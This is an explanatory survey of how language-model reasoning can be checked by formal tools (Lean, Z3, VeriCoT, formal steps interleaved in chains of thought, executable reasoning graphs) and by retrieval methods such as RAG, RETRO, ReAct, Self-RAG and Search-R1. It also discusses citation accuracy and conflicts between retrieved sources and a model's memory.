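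Another advantage of the design is that a critic only has to test an existing plan, whereas a traditional planning program has to search for one, which can take impractically long. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore claim that LLM-Modulo keeps the guarantees of symbolic planners without their limits on search and on the kinds of problem they can express. However, the guarantee covers only the plans the loop accepts, and the loop produces nothing if the model never proposes a good one.

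### How a program reaches a verdict

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. A mathematician or a model writes a statement in Lean and then a proof of it. Helper programs may search for parts of the proof by any method, but they must produce a complete chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel checks every inference and rejects any that is wrong, regardless of what produced it.

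noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists a few things that the kernel does not cover and a reader still has to check. Lean's mathematical library rests on three standard axioms, and a file that adds more may assume what it claims to prove. The keyword "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and Lean still accepts everything that depends on it. Some shortcuts also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which means trusting much more code. A command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals any added ones. The reader must also check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which no command can show.

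Even a simple statement can be mistranslated into Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so its library defines 3 − 5 as 0, and (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Anyone who translates a problem about ordinary subtraction into natural numbers may end up with a valid proof of a different statement.

A satisfiability solver determines whether a list of formulas can all be true at once. To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The conclusion follows if no assignment of values makes them all true. Any assignment that does is a counterexample, which the solver can return. Solvers such as Z3 extend this method to arithmetic and to statements about all members of a group, though on some of these they run out of time or return "unknown". If the premises contradict each other, nothing can make them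 all true, so every conclusion appears to follow. The program should therefore check first that the premises are consistent.

Code execution is the narrowest check. It determines the result of a single calculation, but it checks a program only on the inputs tried, and the tests may be faulty.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | This proof fails, though the statement may be true |
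| Satisfiability solver | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | The premises do not force the conclusion, though it may be true |
| Code execution | The program gave the expected output on the inputs tried | The program gave a different output, or none, on at least one input |

### From sentence to formula to verdict

Take this argument about a visitor to an archive.

1. Dana may enter the archive only if she has signed the rules.
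2. Dana has signed the rules.
3. Therefore Dana may enter the archive.

If the archive also requires an appointment and Dana has none, the first two lines are true and the third is false. Let *S* stand for "Dana has signed" and *E* for "Dana may enter". "Only if" states a requirement, so the first line becomes E → S, which means that if she may enter, she has signed. The second line is S and the third is E.

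The solver tests the third line by checking whether E → S, S and not-E can all be true together. They are all true when S is true and E is false, so the third line does not follow. This counterexample is Dana's actual situation: she has signed and may not enter.

Now suppose the translator reads "only if" as "if" and writes the first line as S → E. The solver gets S → E, S and not-E. The first two formulas imply E, which contradicts the third, so no assignment works and the false line passes. The solver's result is correct in both cases, but here it proves that E follows from a rule that the archive does not have.

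### VeriCoT: checking a chain of thought step by step

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to chains of thought written in ordinary language. A language model translates each step into a formula, and Z3 compares the formula with everything the system has established so far. The system adds the step to the established facts if it follows from them, and reports an error if it contradicts them. Otherwise, the language model looks for premises that would support the step, and Z3 tests again.

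To translate a step, the model first tries to express it with the vocabulary that earlier steps introduced. If that vocabulary can't express a relevant part of the sentence, the model declares new terms and tries again, up to three times.

In one of the paper's examples, children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023.

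- **"Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob."** Nothing is established yet, so this cannot follow from earlier facts. The model finds a premise in the question that is identical to the step, and the step passes.
- **"Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023."** The formula is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18, for which the model has to introduce the term "age". It also supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows.
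- **"A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies."** The source document has a broader rule, for children under 21. With that rule as a premise, the step follows.
- **"Therefore, Charlie qualifies."** This follows from the established facts without any new premise.

The system reports three kinds of failure. A step is a "contradiction" if it conflicts with what came before, "ungrounded" if the model finds no consistent premises that support it, and "untranslatable" if it cannot be expressed in the system's logic. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure in the experiments.

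The example also shows how easily people misjudge a formula. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with the premise about age. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less. Under their rules, the system should call the step ungrounded unless it finds another premise.

Because the premises come from a language model, a false step can pass if the model supplies a false premise that supports it. In the archive example, the false step could pass despite a correct translation if the model offered "anyone who has signed may enter" as common sense. Z3 removes premises that contradict the established facts, but it cannot detect a false premise that is consistent with them. The system can use another language model to check for these. That model judged 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the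 context to be supported by the context, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises to be acceptable.

Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column, derived from their figures, gives how often the chains that failed the check had the right answer.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
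|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

Passing the check is strong evidence for an answer on the logic puzzles, which have explicit facts and rules, but hardly any evidence on the biomedical questions, where most chains fail. A chain with a correct answer may deserve to fail because it contains an unsupported step. Still, Feng and colleagues present the check as a strong predictor of correct answers, and their results support that only weakly outside the puzzles.

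They also sent the errors back to the model for revision. Afterwards, 60.1% of chains passed on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The feedback mostly helped the model write chains that the system could verify. Using the check to select training examples worked somewhat better. A small Qwen model trained on verified chains reached 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% for one trained on randomly chosen chains, though the difference on BioASQ was only about one point.

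### Checking while the model reasons

VeriCoT checks a chain only after the model has finished it, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled everything that follows. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, instead train a model to stop and check as it writes. The model writes a reasoning step in words, then a formal version as code, and an interpreter outside the model runs the code and inserts the result into the text. The model reads the result before it writes the next step. The chain therefore has the form

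s₁, f₁, v₁, s₂, f₂, v₂, …

where *s* is a step in words, *f* its formal version and *v* the interpreter's output.

To motivate the design, Cao and colleagues report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that reached the right answer and 52.4% in chains that reached a wrong one. They take this as evidence that models often reach right answers by invalid reasoning. The figures probably overstate the problem, because a valid step can also count as disproved if the translator got it wrong. The two rates are also surprisingly close if the checks are meant to separate good reasoning from bad.

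Few existing texts alternate between words and formal checks, so the researchers made their own. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four solutions to each problem, and a judge model helped select correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then divided each solution into modules, wrote formal code for every module and predicted the output. A program ran the code and compared the output with the prediction. If the two matched, the module went into the training data. If they differed only in trivial ways, such as capitalisation or rounding, a language model rewrote the sentence to fit the actual output. The researchers discarded the rest.

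This procedure removes code that fails or gives an unexpected result. It cannot guarantee that the code expresses the sentence, because the same model wrote the code and predicted the output. If the model misread "only if" the same way both times, the output would still match the prediction.

After fine-tuning the model on these texts, Cao and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. A response that loops, times out or lacks an extractable answer gets a penalty. Any other response gains or loses points mainly for its final answer, with small adjustments for length, formatting and excessive use of the interpreter. The reward formula has no term for whether a step passed its check, although Cao and colleagues say their approach penalises errors in intermediate steps. The checks affect the reward indirectly, by helping the model reach the right answer.

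They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems with and without formal checks, then averaged the scores over six sets of problems in logic, mathematics and science. After fine-tuning, the average was 49.8% with checks and 36.3% without. After reinforcement learning, it was 51.9% and 37.0%. The gap is large, but the models trained without checks were a weak comparison. Both scored below Qwen's own publicly available instruction-tuned model of the same size, which averaged 43.7%.

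The paper also reports a 10.4% improvement over the previous best 7B models. This is a relative gain over the best model that reasons only in words, which averaged 47.0%. SimpleTIR, which uses Python mainly to calculate, averaged 49.4%, only 2.5 points behind the paper's model. SimpleTIR did much better than that model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (41.0%, compared with 20.8%) and much worse on the logic tasks of KOR-Bench (37.0%, compared with 51.0%). Formal checks seem to help most on problems that depend on logical constraints, while a calculator seems to help more on numerical problems.

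During development, the researchers at first required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every module. The models then stopped calculating. To add two numbers, they would guess the sum and have Z3 confirm it, and they got worse at mathematics. In the final version, the model calculates directly and can use formal checks for logical steps. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the system no longer checks every step.

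The model learns during training to call a checker that stays outside its weights. The checker gives the model a result it did not generate, which R1-Zero lacked. The model still writes the formula that the checker tests.

### Reasoning that runs as a program

A model can also avoid a separate translation step by reasoning in a formal language from the start. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues trained small models to write a graph instead of prose. Each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. A program runs the graph and does all the arithmetic, and the value of the last node is the answer. For the clips that Natalia sold, the graph would contain 48, a node that divides it by 2, and a node that adds the two values.

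The researchers rewarded valid graphs, correct results and overlap with a reference graph. Averaged over four models, this training beat ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning by 59% to 49% on iGSM, a set of generated arithmetic problems, and by 61% to 48% on ProofWriter. On MATH it reached only 19%, compared with 61% for models that wrote free text and were trained on answers. Senatorov and colleagues attribute part of this gap to memorised MATH solutions, which help only the models that write free text. They concede that the format suits only tasks that can be broken into definite operations.

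One of their experiments is a good argument for running the graph rather than using the answer the model states after it. They changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs in GSM8K problems, so that a "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2", and gave the new definitions in the prompt. For Qwen3-4B, running the graph gave the right result on 44.3% of the problems, but the stated answer was right on only 0.2%. On 42%, the model stated the answer to the original problem, which it had presumably memorised.

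A graph can run without error and still compute something the question did not ask for. On the altered GSM8K problems, 72 to 87% of the failures came from graphs that ran but used wrong operations or formulas.

### Formal proofs in mathematics

Mathematics suits an outside checker best because its claims can be stated exactly and Lean has a large library of definitions and theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which *Nature* published in 2025, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, earning rewards for proofs that Lean accepted. A language model produced the training problems by translating millions of problems from natural language into Lean. Translation mistakes did little harm because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem was still useful for training.

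Human experts translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand because the exact statements mattered. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard, though it needed days of computation. For the hardest problems, it first generated and trained on many variants of each one.

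Later systems need less specialised training. Google DeepMind connected general language models to Lean and solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic version of the agent also solved all nine when the researchers reran them, but it cost more on the harder ones. A capable model, a proof checker and a simple loop may now be enough for some research problems. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed roughly the same arrangement for planning.

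OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases illustrate how formal proofs affect checking. In February, the company published attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, with proofs formalised in Lean. On 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release, produced by an unreleased model, but only part of the release had formal proofs.

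The October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

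Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Some revisions repaired proofs, and others corrected claims or clarified assumptions. OpenAI says that it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but a later report credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean's kernel catches a sign error in the middle of a proof because the next line no longer follows.

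Independent mathematicians have checked only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered seven significant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

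The number of failed attempts matters when the checker is imperfect. If a model attempts 4,000 hard problems and an unsound check picks out the successes, a noticeable share of the selected results may be wrong, and nobody can estimate that share without knowing how many attempts failed. The number of failures does not affect whether a Lean proof is valid. Alex Townsend of Cornell University concluded that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

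Readers cannot easily do the checking themselves. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If such a paper has a Lean proof, readers can know that the theorem is true even if they can't follow the argument. Otherwise, an expert has to reconstruct the argument or leave the question open.

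### What if the formal statement is wrong?

The main objection to this view is that formal checking only moves the uncertainty to the translation. Feng and colleagues say that their system can prove that the formal steps follow from the formal premises, but cannot guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. A better solver would not help, since the archive example fails even with a perfect one.

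The translation also relies on the kind of system that proponents of this view distrust. In VeriCoT and in Cao and colleagues' method, a language model writes the formulas, so the sound solver depends on an unsound translator. If the translator turns 5% of the false steps into formulas that pass, then *f* in the earlier equation is 5% for the whole system, however reliable the solver is.

Defenders can reply that a translation is much easier to check than a proof. A research proof may run to a hundred pages, while the theorem it proves may take a few lines. A person who reads those lines, and the definitions they use, can leave everything else to the kernel. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers examine each new problem statement before accepting it, and software checks the submitted proofs. A bad formal statement is also open to inspection. Someone arguing informally can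 misread "only if" just as easily, and may never write the misreading down.

This reply works well where the definitions already exist. The preferred problems for the leaderboard need mostly existing library definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup, but much current research needs far more. Each new definition adds a chance that the formal version will differ from the intended one. Formalising does seem to be taking less effort. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean doesn't check whether a verified result is new or important, so mathematicians still have to judge both.

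Most questions outside mathematics and software have no formal statement. For example, no formula determines whether a contract term is reasonable or which of two treatments suits a patient. LLM-Modulo allows for such questions by including critics for soft constraints, but no proof supports a critic's score for reasonableness, so the guarantee covers only the hard constraints.

Defenders answer more modestly that, for these questions, a formal check can separate an argument's logic from its assumptions. VeriCoT lists the premises that a chain of thought needs and labels each as coming from the question, a document or common sense. Someone who would miss a hidden assumption in a paragraph of legal reasoning may well notice it in the list. On tax law, though, only 15% of chains passed the check at first, and somebody still has to compare the premises of even those chains with the law.

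## The view that the model must consult sources as it reasons

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a tax rule, but not that the rule is still in force. That requires looking up the law, and some researchers want the model to do this itself. When its reasoning depends on a fact, they think it should fetch a passage that states the fact (a step called retrieval), reason from that passage and cite it.

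Proponents first argue that weights store facts poorly. *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes that a model's recall of a fact depends on the model's size and on how often the fact appeared in training, so rare facts tend to get lost. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, note that a model relying on its weights can't easily revise what it has memorised or show where an answer came from. If the facts are stored in documents instead, an editor can correct a single page and a reader can check it.

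*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence about Napoleon's birth to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Everyone has a mother who gave birth to them at some time and place, so a network can learn this once and apply it to Napoleon. The date, the town of Ajaccio and the name Letizia are specific to him. A network has to memorise each such detail separately, and learning one doesn't help it learn the next.

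A model trained on checkable answers, such as R1-Zero, can recheck its algebra, but if a minister resigned after its training ended, it cannot find the successor's name by rechecking its reasoning.

### Nearest-neighbour language models

Researchers have brought the reference into the network at different depths. The shallowest design leaves the network alone and adjusts only its output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a body of text and saved two things at each position: a vector from the last layer that encodes the preceding words, and the word that actually came next. When the model later makes a prediction, a program compares its current vector with the saved ones and finds the 1,024 nearest. It turns their next words into a probability distribution in which nearer neighbours count for more, and mixes this with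 the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y | x)

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is a candidate for the next word, and λ is the weight on retrieval.

The method assumes that it is easier to recognise similar contexts than to predict how they continue. A model can represent "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" in much the same way without being able to name any of his books. Consistent with this assumption, a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia that could retrieve from a store of 3 billion predicted new text better than a model trained on all 3 billion. The store typically helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

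However, the formula does not check anything. Suppose λ is 0.25, which was the best setting on a standard Wikipedia test. The right answer has a probability of 0.1 from the model and 0.8 from the store, and a wrong answer has 0.4 from the model and 0.1 from the store. The mixture gives

- right answer: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275
- wrong answer: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325.

The wrong answer gets the higher combined probability, although the store strongly favours the right one. A verifier would have rejected the wrong answer however high its probability. In this example any λ above 0.3 would give the right result, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.65 worked best when the store held a different kind of text from the training data. But a higher λ also gives the store's mistakes more influence, and the researchers chose λ to predict text well on average, not to get particular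 facts right.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis and colleagues put the reference into the model's input, a design they named retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and had one network turn each passage into a vector. A second network turns the question into a vector, and a program finds the passages whose vectors match it best. The language model then reads the question together with each passage. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *z* a passage, the probability of the answer is a sum over the best few passages:

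p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The model multiplies the retriever's weight for each passage by the probability of the answer given that passage, then adds the products. If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 given the first and 0.2 given the second, the sum is 0.63 + 0.06, or 0.69. In a variant, the model computes this sum separately for each token, so it can draw one word from one passage and the next from another.

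Training doesn't require labels showing which passages are useful. It raises the probability of the recorded answer, which is summed over the retrieved passages. This sum grows when more weight goes to passages that make the answer likely, so the question network learns to find them. With a language model of 400 million parameters, RAG correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 34.5% for T5, which has 11 billion parameters and no retrieval.

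Lewis and colleagues then tested whether replacing the documents would update the answers. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018 and asked who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2018 version it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. This is good evidence for the view because it shows that the answers depended on the documents, although about three in ten answers were wrong even when the years matched.

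RAG also drew on the model's memory. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote about Hemingway's novels, one passage strongly influenced the first word of a title but had less influence on the words after it. The language model could complete "The Sun Also Rises" by itself. A sentence may therefore come partly from a source and partly from memory, and readers can't tell from the text which part is which.

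### Passages inside the layers

In RAG, a retrieved passage enters as text and goes through the same layers as the question. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built a model called RETRO that processes retrieved text separately. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from a database, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document. A small encoder turns the retrieved text into vectors. Every third layer from the sixth on uses cross-attention to draw on these vectors, just as ordinary attention draws on earlier positions in the text.

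With a database of about 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a large collection of texts, despite having 25 times fewer parameters. But it isn't designed to look up a particular claim. The search uses the chunk that the model has just finished and returns text that resembles it, whether or not that text is relevant to the next statement. The facts also stay in the weights, since RETRO performed only slightly worse than an ordinary transformer when retrieval was switched off.

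Of these three early designs, only RAG is still used in current systems, in a simpler form. Zhao and colleagues describe it as fetching documents and placing them before the model's input, and *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it in nearly the same way. This form omits Lewis and colleagues' sum. The model receives all the passages at once, and its attention layers determine how much each one counts. RAG probably survived partly because any language model can take more text as input, while RETRO needs additional layers and the nearest-neighbour method needs access to internal vectors.

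### Models that leave facts to a database

The most fundamental of the designs changes what the weights learn. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. They call these large memory language models, though *Co-LMLM* and other later work use the name limited memory language models.

They first had GPT-4o annotate the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on a filtered version of these annotations and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each of which links an entity and a relation to a value, such as Napoleon and birth date to 15 August 1769. They also inserted a lookup command before each such value in the training text. Ordinary pretraining penalises the model for predicting any token badly, but their crucial change was to exclude the values returned by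 the database from the training objective. The model is therefore trained to look up the date and to continue sensibly once it appears, but not to memorise it.

As the trained model writes, a special token interrupts it. The model then names an entity and a relation, a program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues writing.

Zhao and colleagues had the models write short biographies and measured the share of facts that a trusted source supported. A model with 382 million parameters that looked up facts in a database scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for one trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. Deleting a database entry made the model lose that fact without retraining.

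These results come from small models trained only on Wikipedia, and 31.9% means that a source supported fewer than a third of the facts. RAG did worse than a lookup model of similar size on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but much better at completing statements with a missing fact (75.8% against 58.7%). The comparison was also uneven, because the RAG baseline's scores without retrieval are those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data. *Co-LMLM* replaces the fixed entity-and-relation entries with a more flexible index, and trains the model's queries together with its next-token predictions.

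### Searching between steps of reasoning

A single search at the start is often too little, because the right query may depend on what an earlier search returns. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. Asked which of two magazines is older, the model might write that it needs both founding dates, then write a command to search Wikipedia for the first magazine. A program runs the command and adds the opening sentences of the article to the text. The model notes the date, searches for the second magazine, compares the dates and answers.

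Searching did not consistently make the model more accurate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, ReAct got 27.4% right, while ordinary chain of thought got 29.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct got 60.9% and chain of thought got 56.3%. To see why, Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA answers and classified the wrong ones by hand.

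| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Answer right but worded differently from the record | 29% | 28% |

With search, invented facts or reasoning caused none of ReAct's wrong answers in the sample and appeared in 6% of its right ones, compared with 14% for chain of thought. But searching made another kind of error worse. The model sometimes repeated the same thought and search, and a poor search result could derail it. Combining the two methods gave the best scores. On FEVER, accuracy rose to 64.6% when the model first wrote 21 chains of thought and searched only if fewer than half of them agreed.

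The model in these experiments, PaLM, dates from 2022, and current models lose track of their reasoning far less easily. Today's research agents still use the loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that on planning tasks the benefit came from prompt examples that closely resembled the problem, and that alternating thought and action contributed nothing. This casts doubt on ReAct as a way to plan, but it has less bearing on factual questions, where the search supplies information the model may lack.

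ReAct does not include a step that judges whether a passage supports what the model writes. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added one by extending the model's vocabulary. The new tokens record four judgements: whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the model's sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale from 1 to 5. When the model decides to search, it takes several passages, writes a candidate sentence from each one and judges each candidate. A program then ranks the candidates by

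score = p(sentence) + w₁ · s(relevant) + w₂ · s(supported) + w₃ · s(useful),

where each *s* is the probability the model gives to the best judgement of that kind, and the weights are set by the user.

Of the lookup methods, Self-RAG comes closest to a check inside the model. But it ranks sentences by a weighted sum, so other considerations can outweigh the evidence, as in the nearest-neighbour mixture. Suppose one sentence has a probability of 0.7 and a support score of 0.3, another has 0.3 and 0.6, and they are otherwise equal. With a weight of 1 on support, the poorly supported sentence wins by 1.0 to 0.9. With a weight of 2, it loses by 1.3 to 1.5. Self-RAG can also apply a hard rule that discards unsupported sentences, which is closer to verification. Even then, the model itself assesses support, using a standard it learned from a second model trained on GPT-4's labels.

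Producing such labels costs money. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes how researchers moved from prompting to training on examples, and then to reinforcement learning because good examples are hard to collect in quantity. Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 extends the method behind R1-Zero to searching. Whenever the model writes a search query between two markers, a program runs the query and inserts three passages into the chain of thought. The model can search several times before it answers. It is rewarded only if its final answer exactly matches the recorded one.

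Jin and colleagues excluded the inserted passages from the training calculation, because the algorithm would otherwise adjust the probability of every token in an attempt, including those the model did not write. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 43.1% with this exclusion and 34.3% without it. The same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 30.4% with ordinary RAG and 27.6% when trained by reinforcement learning without search. The improvement over RAG was particularly large on questions that require several facts, such as those in MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 5.8% to 19.6%.

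These gains show that a model can learn when to search and what to search for when it is rewarded only for correct answers. However, the questions all had short recorded answers, and the only source was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much cleaner than the open web. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model used its sources, so an attempt that finds the right passage but answers correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that relies on the passage.

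### Do the cited sources support the claims?

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) checked chains of thought step by step in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers that three older models wrote without consulting any sources. For each step, annotators decided whether it was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared the facts with up to three passages from Wikipedia. For inferences, they assumed the stated facts were true and judged only whether the step followed. For example, if a model's answer lists the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, the conclusion that Texas has more people is a correct inference from a false figure.

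Annotators judged 1,063 of 1,250 inferences correct (85%), but found full support for only 864 of the 1,979 factual steps (about 44%). Of the 1,002 answers, 200 were correct in every step. These results are the best evidence for the view that models need sources, because a logic checker would have passed most of these chains.

The steps outside the 44% were not necessarily false. Wikipedia may not cover a point, and a quarter of the questions were chosen because they asked for estimates that are hard to support, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The annotators also disagreed often enough that Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers as borderline. If people often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence, an automatic judge will not be much more dependable.

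Current research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, so readers can check the sources the agents chose. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models in this role, checking whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the claim was factually accurate. The models nearly always passed the first two checks and did worst on the third. When they searched more, their accuracy fell, but the links looked just as good. A reader who only checks that a few links open and look relevant will therefore miss the most common problem.

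*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from two benchmarks. In the first, from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would have 11 bad ones from Deep Research and 3 from Claude. The second, DRACO, uses tasks taken from actual use of Perplexity, a search assistant. The best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The benchmarks set different tasks and score them differently, so the gap between 94% and 65% does not show that citations have become worse. Newer models may also do better.

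The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) prints its instructions to the language model that acts as judge. For citation recall, a factual sentence that needs a citation but has none scores zero. For citation precision, a passage counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the sentence. A citation can therefore pass when a report states that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost four million pounds, but the source gives only the year. REVEAL's annotators would have called the same sentence only partly attributable.

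### Citations added after the answer

A cited document can support a claim without having helped produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. Otherwise, the model already had an answer and then found a document that matched it. Such a citation may be correct, but it may also be wrong, for example if the model picked the document only because the answer's words appear in it.

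Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often models add citations after the fact. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They then compared an instruction-tuned model with three search agents trained from it with rewards for correct answers, the same kind of training Search-R1 used. The agents added citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more, as one would expect from a reward that does not depend on the sources. The study was small and ran on free computing resources, so the exact rate may not apply to large commercial systems.

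An unfaithful citation is harmless to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, as long as the source supports the claim, because the reader can open the page and check. It matters more to people who maintain the documents. If a hospital updates its dosage guidelines and the model's answer came from memory, the model may keep giving the old dose while citing the new page. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with the two editions of Wikipedia tested whether answers depended on the documents. Researchers could test current systems in a similar way, by changing a document and checking whether the answer changes.

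### When a source contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval is most useful when a document contradicts the model's memory, since otherwise the model could have answered without it. Researchers call this disagreement a context-memory conflict. They distinguish it from conflicts between documents and from inconsistencies within the model's memory, which show up when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

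Early experiments on whether models follow the document seem to contradict one another. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and others found in 2021 that models answered from memory 47% of the time, while Xie and others found in 2024 that models followed the document 96% of the time. The quality of the documents probably explains the difference. Longpre's group replaced one name in an existing passage, which can make the text less coherent, while Xie's group gave the models fluent passages written to support the new claim. The number of passages also matters. In a third experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

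Models mostly follow a well-written source, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that they are least likely to do so when the fact is disputed or changes over time. These traits were better predictors of whether a model would follow the document than how well known the fact was. Retrieval is therefore least effective for facts that change, which are the main reason for using it.

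Following the source can also be a mistake. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that passages contradicting a model's memory lowered performance on every kind of task that needed knowledge, including those the model was supposed to answer from memory alone. On these memory-only tasks, models were better at ignoring the passage when it was less plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such questions fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it saw a highly plausible passage that contradicted what it knew. A reliable system would have to follow the document when it is right and rely on memory when it is wrong, and it cannot distinguish these cases by plausibility alone.

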